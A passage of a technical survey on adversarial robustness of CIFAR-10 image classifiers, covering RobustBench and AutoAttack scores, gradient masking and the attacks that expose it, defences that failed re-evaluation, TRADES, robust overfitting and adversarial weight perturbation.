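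Xie and colleagues then ran 17 attacks in sequence. For nine of the ten networks, the resulting scores were 0.07 to 0.18 percentage points below AutoAttack's, a difference of 7 to 18 images out of 10,000. The tenth network, which mixes the outputs of two classifiers, scored 0.99 points lower, another sign that AutoAttack is weakest on unusual designs. RobustBench had not adopted these lower figures by April 2026, so the scores in its best-known column are still slightly too high, even for ordinary networks. For example, it lists Wang and colleagues' network at 70.69%, while the 17 attacks reduced its accuracy to 70.56%.

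Adding more of AutoAttack's own attacks also makes little difference. A larger version, AutoAttack+, includes the untargeted forms of APGD and FAB. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) applied it to one network, apparently an ImageNet model, and found that it raised attack success by 0.08 points for more than five times the computation. Some evaluators now leave out parts of the test instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB, which it describes as much less effective than the other attacks, and uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Its scores are about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's for the same networks. That difference is larger than the gap between the February and August 2023 records, so scores from a shortened test can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's.

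Differences of 0.07 to 0.18 points are too small to reorder the records. The two closest successive records, 70.69% and 71.07%, are 0.38 points apart, and under the 17 attacks the gap was 0.44. Xie and colleagues did not test the current record network, the WRN-94-16 at 73.71%, and both of its RobustBench figures still come from AutoAttack alone. If it behaves like the nine ordinary networks they tested, a heavier attack would lower its robust accuracy to about 73.6%.

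## Claims that fell under re-evaluation

In a paper for ICLR 2018, Jacob Buckman and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10. Had it held up, that result would still be the record by more than six points. In February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the same defence with a better method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and reduced its robust accuracy to 30%.

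The defence made the gradients useless for finding adversarial images, but the images still existed. This is called gradient masking, and it is why many claims failed re-evaluation over the next six years. Others failed because the original evaluations used attacks that were too weak.

### Gradient masking and the attacks that get around it

PGD works only if a small step along the signs of the gradient raises the loss. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can break that condition, on purpose or by accident.

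Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They arise when part of the classifier is not differentiable or its arithmetic is numerically unstable. Buckman's defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of zeros and ones, where a digit is 1 if the value exceeds that digit's threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.66 can move by 8/255 (about 0.031) in either direction without changing a digit, so its gradient is zero. A value of 0.68 can rise past 0.7 and switch on a seventh digit, but its gradient is also zero, so PGD cannot find this change.

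Defences with a random component produce stochastic gradients. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defence then classifies the image using a different draw.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process an image many times, feeding each result into the next round. Computing derivatives through all the rounds is like computing them through an extremely deep network, where the derivatives tend to shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

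These forms correspond closely to the three kinds of classifier that RobustBench excludes from its rankings. An ordinary-looking network can also have masked gradients, as the Atzmon network did when its cross-entropy gradient vanished.

For parts that have no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, which gives the true loss. On the backward pass, the attacker swaps the awkward part for a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. Many defences clean the picture with a preprocessor $g$ before an ordinary classifier $f$ labels it. A cleaned picture should look much like the original, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can pretend that the derivative of $g$ is 1:

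$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and uses that gradient to change the uncleaned image. The gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The smooth function must replace the original one only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on the forward pass too, the attack became far weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence.

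To attack a defense that uses randomness, the attacker computes the gradient for several random draws and steps along the mean. This works because the gradient of an average loss equals the average of the gradients. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation (EOT).

Attackers can also avoid using the defence's gradients. A transfer attack computes the adversarial images on a substitute network, as attackers had to in Madry's 2017 contest. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Transfer attacks become much stronger if the substitute is almost identical to the target. Gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack need no substitute.

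Some signs point to masked gradients before anyone has built a better attack. A multi-step attack should beat a one-step attack, an attacker who knows the weights should beat one who does not, and a large enough budget should reduce any classifier to chance accuracy. If any of these does not hold, the attack is probably at fault and the network is less robust than it looks.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

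Athalye and colleagues examined the nine ICLR 2018 papers that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge and offered no formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues' attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Six of the nine papers used CIFAR-10, five of them at a budget of 0.031, which is just under 8/255.

Thermometer encoding showed one of the symptoms above. The original evaluation used an attack designed for encoded images and measured 80% accuracy for an adversarially trained network. Adversarial images transferred from an adversarially trained network without the encoding left only 67%, even though that attacker knew less about the model. With BPDA, accuracy was 30%. For a network with the encoding but no adversarial training, the original evaluation had measured 50%, and BPDA reduced that to 0%.

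Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some neurons in each layer whenever the network classifies an image. The original evaluation used a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step and fixed a division by near-zero numbers that had made the gradients explode, and accuracy fell to 0%. It stayed below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten trials.

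PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each input image with a more probable one nearby, to try to remove the attack. The paper reported 46% robust accuracy with a normally trained classifier and argued that attackers could not differentiate through the replacement procedure. The BPDA attack lowered accuracy to 9% by treating the procedure as the identity when computing gradients. LID, a detector, was not meant as a defence. Even when the attacker ignored the detector, it missed adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence. Accuracy under this attack was 5%.

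The two CIFAR-10 defences that survived re-evaluation were both forms of adversarial training. Cascade adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 16% at a budget of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. The version of adversarial training from Madry's group keeps over 70% accuracy at that budget.

Madry's network kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, no lower than the 45.8% his group had reported. It has no non-differentiable step, randomness or processing loop, so the attacks had no such obstacle to work around. Earlier attacks had already succeeded on about half the images, which suggests that the network's gradients are useful to an attacker. Madry's group had also run all the checks for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

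A network trained with thermometer encoding kept 30% accuracy under BPDA, while Madry's training without the encoding kept 47%. The thermometer encoding paper had trained its network against its own weak attack, so the network learned to resist only that attack. Adding PixelDefend to Madry's training gave no extra robustness.

### Claimed and re-measured scores, 2019 and 2020

More claims failed re-evaluation in the following two years. The first column below gives the score each defence paper reported, as collected by Croce and Hein. The middle column gives each network's accuracy under Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, with cross-entropy loss alone. The last column gives the best-known figure on RobustBench.

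| Defence | Clean accuracy | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 7.40% |
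| Hidden-space restriction | 89.16% | 32.32% | 8.16% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.26% |

All seven networks are less robust than Madry's, which has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. If the claimed accuracy for adversarial interpolation had been right, no network would have beaten it until February 2023.

The top four rows are variants of adversarial training that use training images that are weaker than those from seven-step PGD or take less computation to generate. On each of them, cross-entropy Auto-PGD gives a robust accuracy within four points of the claim, so the original attacks were probably about as strong as a cross-entropy attack could be. The problem was the loss. With the untargeted DLR loss, a ratio of logit differences designed by Croce and Hein, Auto-PGD reduced robust accuracy to between 40% and 50%. When it targeted each wrong class in turn,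 it reduced robust accuracy to between 33% and 38%. A second bilateral network, which is not on the leaderboard, fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, the largest drop among the deterministic CIFAR-10 networks they tested.

These four networks have clean accuracy three to six points higher than Madry's network and robust accuracy seven to fifteen points lower. Their developers had found a different balance between the two and mistaken it for a gain in robustness.

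Hidden-space restriction pushes the network's internal features for different classes apart, and Jacobian regularization shapes the network's gradients during training. Both defenses seemed robust because the original attacks were too weak. One run of a competent gradient attack, with no special techniques, brings the robust accuracy of each below 10%.

ClusTR, a clustering-based training method from June 2020, is at the bottom of the leaderboard. It has 91.03% clean accuracy but, like a normally trained network, 0.00% robust accuracy.

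The remaining row, k-winners-take-all, is a case of deliberate masking. An ordinary network passes the output of each layer through a function called a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. This defence keeps only the $k$ largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive, and the loss then jumps. Between jumps the loss hardly changes, so the gradient is accurate only over a region far too small to help an attacker.

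AutoAttack was only partly effective, leaving robust accuracy at 18.50%. FAB, which searches for the smallest successful perturbation, caused no misclassifications. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, well below the result of any gradient attack. RobustBench lists a lower figure of 7.40% because one more run of Auto-PGD and 30 runs of Square Attack caused further misclassifications.

### Adaptive attacks on thirteen defences

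An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Few defence papers included one in 2017, but by 2020 most new defence papers did. To find out whether these attacks were effective, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences based on a range of ideas from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and broke all of them.

They picked the defences before attacking them and reported every result, so they did not select for failure. But the sample wasn't random, so we can't infer what share of all published defences would fail. The makers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the makers of the thirteenth never replied.

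The table gives the CIFAR-10 results that can be compared with a claimed accuracy. ME-Net and Mixup Inference modify the input image at test time.

| Defence | Budget | Claimed | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, detectors as classifier | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |
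| Asymmetrical adversarial training, separate classifier | 8/255 | 30% | 11% |
| ME-Net, normally trained | 8/255 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference, adversarially trained | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |

Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-winners-take-all by smoothing out the jumps in the network's loss. At each of 100 steps, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image, or two million gradient computations per image. The attack left the network with almost no robustness, although the same network without the defence would have kept some from its adversarial training.

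Ensemble diversity trains several networks to assign different probabilities to the wrong classes. The original evaluation used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the budget, which from a random starting point can cross only half of the permitted range. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, adding more steps cut it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%. A different type of attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image and works back towards the original, cut it to zero. These results are for a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255.

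The error-correcting defence combined many binary classifiers whose joint outputs formed a code word for each class. Its original evaluation included a warning sign, nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy on the test set. The reported accuracy was too high because a chain of exponentials and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the chain gave the attacker usable gradients without changing what the classifier computed.

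Another defence replaced the usual training loss with one that measures the distance between an image's features and a fixed centre for each class. Its logits were so far apart, one near 0 and the rest near −200, that the cross-entropy gradient was useless. Croce and Hein list a claimed robust accuracy of 31.4% for a network of this type. Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss and at 0.00% with the targeted DLR loss. Working separately, Tramèr and colleagues attacked the distances directly and reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

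*The Odds are Odd* proposed detecting adversarial images rather than classifying them correctly. The defence adds random noise to an image and measures how much the logits move, because noise affects images from standard attacks differently from ordinary images. The paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues searched for adversarial images whose logits matched those of a real photograph from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of these images.

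Asymmetrical adversarial training, which trains one detector per class, kept only part of its claimed robustness. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the claim to hold, but they found one flaw in the original adaptive attack. It raised the scores of all the wrong detectors when it needed to fool only one. Correcting this lowered the robust accuracy of the defense's stronger version from 55% to 37%, less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only one more point, and the design gives no reason to suspect masked gradients. Tramèr and colleagues think 37% is close to the true figure.

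Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses they examined and that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AutoAttack, which appeared a month later, runs automatically, but Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test.

### Defences that act at test time

Mixup Inference averages the logits of 15 blends of each input with other images. Each blend is 60% input, which shrinks an 8/255 perturbation to 4.8/255. The original paper's adaptive attack averaged several adversarial images, each generated without accounting for the blending. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the blending at each step of the attack. This reduced the network's accuracy to 43.9%, against 42.5% for the same network without blending. They stopped the attack early because it was slow, and a longer run might well have closed the gap.

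ME-Net deletes a random share of each image's pixels and fills them in by matrix completion. The original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the random deletions. The results in the table come from an attack that averaged over 40 deletions at each step. Under this attack, the adversarially trained version had 32% accuracy, below the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches through adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was too weak. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Croce and Hein measured 26.3% for the adversarially trained version, compared with a published 52.8%, and 18.2% for the version without adversarial training, compared with a published 40.8%.

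They also tested JEM, which is both a classifier and a generative model and can refine an image through a few random steps before labelling it.

| Refinement steps | Claimed | Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| One | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| Ten | 47.6% | 9.92% |

The claimed gain from ten steps of refinement was almost 28 points. The re-measured gain is 3.6 points, which may still be too high because Croce and Hein attacked the version without refinement and reused the resulting images on the other two versions.

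Among the randomized defences tested at 8/255, an ensemble of five noisy residual networks lost the least robust accuracy. It fell about six points in the same tests, from a claimed 51.48% to 45.56%, which is slightly above Madry's network.

PixelDefend and JEM's refinement are early forms of purification. More recent versions use a diffusion model, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it. RobustBench excludes these defences from its leaderboard because they have random components, and it excludes many defences that adapt to each picture because they run optimization at test time. The leaderboard has therefore not checked high scores for either kind, so readers need results from an independent attack that includes the whole procedure.

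### Two defences that misled AutoAttack

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too. In the RobustBench figures below, each modified network builds on one of the record networks.

| Addition | Record network unchanged | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-ODE layer on a WRN-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on a WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
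| MeanSparse on a RaWRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

The neural-ODE defence (2021) starts from the WRN-70-16 with which Rebuffi and colleagues set the March 2021 record and adds a layer that solves a differential equation. The layer is designed so that a slightly disturbed input drifts back to a stable point. Under AutoAttack, the layer added 4.7 points. The lower figure comes from adding a transfer attack, which runs Auto-PGD on the original network, where gradients are ordinary, and tries the resulting images on the modified one. Transfer attacks are usually weak, but here the two networks are nearly the same.

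RobustBench flags the AutoAttack score of the neural-ODE network as potentially unreliable. It doesn't flag either MeanSparse network.

MeanSparse comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*. It needs no new training. For each channel of a finished network, one pass through the training set gives the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values that reach the activation function. The operator then replaces every value close to the mean with the mean itself:

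$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The argument is that values near the mean are the most common and therefore carry the least information, so flattening them should do the classifier little harm and keep an attacker from combining many small changes. A single number $\alpha$ sets the width of the flattened band for the whole network. If a channel's values followed a bell curve, $\alpha=0.25$ would flatten about a fifth of them.

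Amini and colleagues found that clean accuracy on the largest network fell only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.63%, and announced 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack as a new record.

The operator's output is constant inside the band, so its derivative there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients. They offer two replies, both from experiments on a much smaller network, a ResNet-18.

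Accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, rose from 57.37% to 60.30% with $\alpha=0.2$. But Auto-PGD with two losses had already reduced the same modified network's accuracy to 50.37%, so the Square Attack result doesn't show whether the images that survive Auto-PGD are robust.

The other is an adaptive attack, 50-step PGD with an added penalty on changes to the values inside the band, which the operator would erase anyway. It lowered the modified network's accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still two points above the original network's 51.56% under PGD. Amini and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement is real. Yet the attack's gradients still pass through the flat band, and the penalty only discourages changes there. The attack is also weaker than Auto-PGD, which was not adapted to MeanSparse but had reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.37%.

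The leaderboard's lower figures came from BPDA, a method that was already six years old. Combined with BPDA, Auto-PGD can ignore the flat band on the backward pass and push values out of it. This lowered the robust accuracy of both MeanSparse networks to 0.61 and 2.13 points below that of the networks they came from. The choice of $\alpha$ had probably made the problem worse, because Amini and colleagues searched for the value that gave the highest robust accuracy under a gradient attack, and such a search can favor gradient masking as readily as real robustness.

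### What the failed claims share

Most of the broken defences add something to a classifier, such as an encoding, a cleaning step, an unusual layer or a vote among several networks. Where we can compare them with plain adversarial training, the addition helped little or did harm. Mixup Inference gained 1.4 points under an attack that stopped early. The neural-ODE layer and MeanSparse lost between 0.6 and 2.4 points, ME-Net at least eight, and thermometer encoding 17. By contrast, all ten entries in the record table classify images with a single differentiable network produced by adversarial training.

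Better attacks explain little of why these claims fell. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined with tools that were already well known. The original evaluations had used attacks suited to earlier networks and, in several cases, adaptive attacks whose objective did not match the attacker's goal. A defence's developers also have less reason than anyone else to keep looking for an attack that works once one has failed.

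Readers can best protect themselves by checking how the unmodified network does under the same attack, and whether the attack handles each added part by BPDA, by averaging or by transfer from the original. The MixedNUTS paper adapts AutoAttack to its own design, a mixture of two classifiers, and reports that this lowered robust accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71%. RobustBench ranks the network by the lower figure.

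Tramèr and colleagues note that these results don't show the ideas themselves are useless. When they removed ME-Net's cleaning step and attacked the classifier alone, which had never trained on adversarial images, they couldn't push its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images had apparently given it a little robustness, though far less than the claimed 35%.

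## The slow period of 2019 and 2020 for models trained on CIFAR-10 alone

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proposed TRADES, which keeps the training loop of Madry's group and changes the loss. Unlike some methods from this period, TRADES held up under better attacks. The paper's network has a robust accuracy of 53.08%, nine points above Madry's. For the next fifteen months, no model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images beat that score by as much as one point.

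### The TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues divide robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of unaltered images a classifier mislabels, and boundary error is the share it labels correctly when unaltered but mislabels after some change within the budget. The Madry network has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%, for a robust error of 55.96%.

Madry's loss is the cross-entropy on the attacked picture, so it mixes the two errors. TRADES has a separate term for each:

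$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered picture. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the network's ten class probabilities for the unaltered picture with those for the attacked one. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The inner attack searches for the change to the picture that maximizes the divergence, and the weight update then reduces it. This pushes the boundary between classes away from the training pictures.

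Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat probability 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the worst permitted change to the picture shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The first term is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 6, the value used for the paper's main result, the second term contributes 1.36, about thirteen times as much as the first. The loss penalizes this shift in probabilities even though the network still labels the attacked picture correctly.

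The second term does not use the label, so it also works on unlabeled images. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so PGD could not move from that point. The attack therefore starts from a small amount of random noise.

The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the defender gives up for robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than a WideResNet, and tested with 20-step PGD.

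| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four. From 1 to 5, robust accuracy rises by about as much as clean accuracy falls.

The paper also includes an artificial problem in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes on intervals as wide as the attacker's budget. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any input into the neighbouring interval. A classifier that gives every input the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. CIFAR-10 images do not alternate between classes like this, so the example doesn't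 show how much of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable.

Zhang and colleagues reported 84.92% clean accuracy for the WRN-34-10 with β = 6, and 56.61% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD (56.43% with 1,000 steps). AutoAttack later lowered this score and the Madry network's 47.04% by three to four points each, so the lead stayed almost unchanged at nine points.

The TRADES score of 53.08% used a budget of 0.031, slightly under 8/255, which raised it a little. A later group trained TRADES networks five times at each budget and got averages of 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255. The original score would therefore probably be about 52.7% at 8/255.

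### Fifteen months within one point

RobustBench has 15 entries dated 2019 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, led by TRADES. The second-best, a network trained so that its loss is nearly linear around each image, has 52.84% robust accuracy, and nine of the 15 are below Madry's 44.04%. Papers from 2020 raised the top score slightly.

| Method | Published | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
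|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 2019 | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% (at 0.031) |
| Local linearization | 2019 | WRN-40-8 | 86.28% | 52.84% |
| Self-adaptive training | 2020 | WRN-34-10 | 83.48% | 53.34% (at 0.031) |
| Plain adversarial training, stopped early | 2020 | WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 2020 | WRN-34-10 | 84.52% | 53.51% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 2020 | WRN-34-20 | 85.14% | 53.74% |

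The increase from 53.08% to 53.74% amounts to 66 test images. Over the same period, other papers claimed 57% to 69% for methods that re-evaluation later put below the Madry network, so anyone relying on the published claims would have thought progress was steady.

The fourth row of the table is Madry's 2017 method on a larger network, with the weights saved at a better point in training.

### Robust overfitting

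In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Madry's training and measured the error under attack throughout. They trained a WideResNet of width 10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

Shortly after the first learning-rate drop, robust test accuracy under 10-step PGD rose sharply to 56.8%. It then fell for the rest of training and ended at 48.6%, a loss of 8.2 points. Over the same epochs, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising and clean test accuracy improved slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so the decline was not visible in the training loss or the clean accuracy.

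Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It is surprising because normally trained networks rarely behave this way and are usually trained for as long as possible. They found the same pattern on three other image datasets. Robust accuracy fell by 6.6 points on the house-number set SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the curves were much noisier. With one-step attacks in training, the drop on CIFAR-10 was 6.1 points. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves with the same rise in robust error, and none matched the best epoch reached with a sudden drop in the learning rate.

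TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to the end of a 200-epoch schedule, its robust error rose from 45.0% at the best epoch to 50.6%. The TRADES paper describes 100 epochs of training, but the released code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76, almost exactly where the robust error is lowest. The Madry network's training had no such early stop, so part of TRADES's nine-point lead came from when training ended.

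Rice and colleagues took the best checkpoint from plain adversarial training and ran the TRADES paper's 20-step attack on it. The model reached 57.7% robust accuracy, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Under their own, slightly stronger PGD attack, it reached 56.8% and TRADES reached 55.0%. They concluded that early stopping matches the gains of nearly all the newer training methods.

Choosing the best epoch by its test score could inflate the result, because it uses test data to select the model. "Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" checked this by holding out 1,000 training images and stopping when robust accuracy on them was highest. A PreAct ResNet-18, the small network used for most of the paper's comparisons, reached 53.1% this way, against 53.3% when the epoch was picked on the test set, so the inflation is small.

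They also tried standard methods for reducing overfitting on the same small network. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images. The table shows accuracies under 10-step PGD, converted from their error rates.

| Remedy | End of training | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping early on held-out pictures | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
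| L2 penalty on the weights | 44.8% or 48.6% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra pictures | 52.9% | 59.8% |

None of the methods that use only CIFAR-10 beats early stopping by more than half a point, even at its best epoch. Training with extra images adds 6.5 points. The paper gives two different final figures for the L2 penalty.

### How much the 2017 method could have reached

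Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network has 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, 9.38 points above Madry's network. But it is a WRN-34-20, twice as wide as Madry's 2017 WRN-34-10, so it has about four times as many parameters.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) made the missing comparisons in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained both sizes with plain adversarial training and identical settings, saved the model from the best epoch, and evaluated it with AutoAttack. They also varied weight decay, which tends to keep weights small by shrinking each one by a small fraction at every update.

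| Network | Weight decay | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, WRN-34-10, no early stop | 0.0002 | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10, best epoch | 0.0002 | 48.72% |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10, best epoch | 0.0005 | 52.19% |
| Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-20, best epoch | 0.0005 | 53.26% |
| Rice and colleagues, WRN-34-20, best epoch | 0.0005 | 53.42% |

The larger network accounts for about one of the 9.38 points. Rice and colleagues found a similar effect at depth 28, where doubling the width raised accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points. So the 2017 method could have gained roughly eight points on the 2017 network.

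Early stopping alone doesn't explain the eight-point gain from 44.04% to 52.19%. The rise to 48.72% came from choosing the best epoch, training with ten attack steps instead of seven, and using a shorter schedule. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 accounts for the rest. These splits are approximate because they depend on the order of the changes.

### Weight decay and other neglected settings

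Pang and colleagues collected the training settings of 21 adversarial-training papers from their text and code. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256. Only two of the 21, TRADES and the paper by Rice and colleagues, stopped training early.

Robust accuracy is sensitive to these settings, though clean accuracy mostly is not. On a WRN-34-10, going from the lowest to the highest of the three weight decays left clean accuracy at about 86% but raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.43% to 52.19%, a gain of 5.76 points. The gain under 10-step PGD was 7.15 points. Both gains are many times the 0.66 points that separate the top scores of 2019 and early 2020.

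Lower weight decay makes the network learn faster and overfit sooner, so Pang and colleagues tested whether stopping sooner would recover the lost robust accuracy. They dropped the learning rate at epoch 40, just before the networks with low weight decay began to overfit, but those networks still ended with lower robust accuracy. Weight decay therefore affects robust accuracy in some way other than by delaying overfitting.

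Other choices had smaller or more avoidable effects:

- Replacing stochastic gradient descent with the Adam optimizer cost 5.7 points of robust accuracy on a WRN-34-10.
- Batches of 512 pictures cost 6.4 points under PGD, but raising the learning rate in proportion reduced the loss to 1.1.
- Label smoothing, which gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability, gained up to 0.8.
- Starting with a low learning rate or a small budget and raising it gradually made almost no difference.

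Combining the useful changes raised robust accuracy by less than the sum of their individual gains. With a smooth activation function and mild label smoothing, the plain WRN-34-10 reached 53.01%.

Weight decay also affects the robust accuracy of TRADES. Pang and colleagues retrained it with the original settings and got 51.85% at the 0.031 budget, over a point below the published network. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the same code averaged 54.28% over five runs. Their WRN-34-20 version, in which the only substantive change was to weight decay, scores 54.39% on RobustBench at the full 8/255, higher than every score in the table of 2019 and 2020 methods.

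With the same settings, TRADES had 1.0 to 1.9 points higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training and somewhat lower clean accuracy. The claim that early stopping matches TRADES is therefore slightly too strong, but the advantage is much smaller than the nine-point gap between the two published networks. A researcher who compared a new loss with an undertrained version of the old one in 2019 could easily have measured an improvement of several points that had nothing to do with the loss.

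### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) ended the stall in April 2020. The paper started from the same overfitting. After 200 epochs of training, its PreAct ResNet-18 correctly classified 84% of the training images under attack but only 43% of the test images. For normally trained networks, the gap between training and test accuracy stays below ten points.

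Wu and colleagues measured how fast the loss under attack grows when the weights move a short distance in a random direction, with fresh attacks computed at each new position. Until the best epoch the loss hardly changed, which means the weights were in a flat region. Afterwards the region became steeper as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. TRADES, early stopping and extra images all led to flatter regions than plain training, so they decided to train for flatness directly.

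Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), applies the min-max idea a second time. With $\rho(\theta)$ for the average loss on attacked pictures at weights $\theta$, and $v$ for a change to the weights, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ \rho(\theta+v),\qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l .$$

The limit is relative to the size of each layer because a fixed limit would mean little in a network with ReLU activations, where one can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output. With $\gamma=0.005$, the value they used, a layer whose weights have a norm of 20 may move by up to 0.1.

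For each batch, training goes through three stages. First, the program attacks the pictures with ten PGD steps, as in ordinary adversarial training. Second, it keeps the attacked pictures fixed, computes the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to the weights, and moves every layer a short way uphill, within its limit. All the pictures in the batch share this one change, whereas each picture has its own $\delta$. Third, it computes the gradient again at the shifted weights, removes the shift, and takes the usual downhill step from the original position:

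$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta+v).$$

The network thus learns weights for which the loss stays low under any small change. The second stage adds about 8% to the training time, and repeating it brought little further benefit. Random changes to the weights had to be as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as adversarial changes of 0.5% of their size, and random changes that large made the network hard to train.

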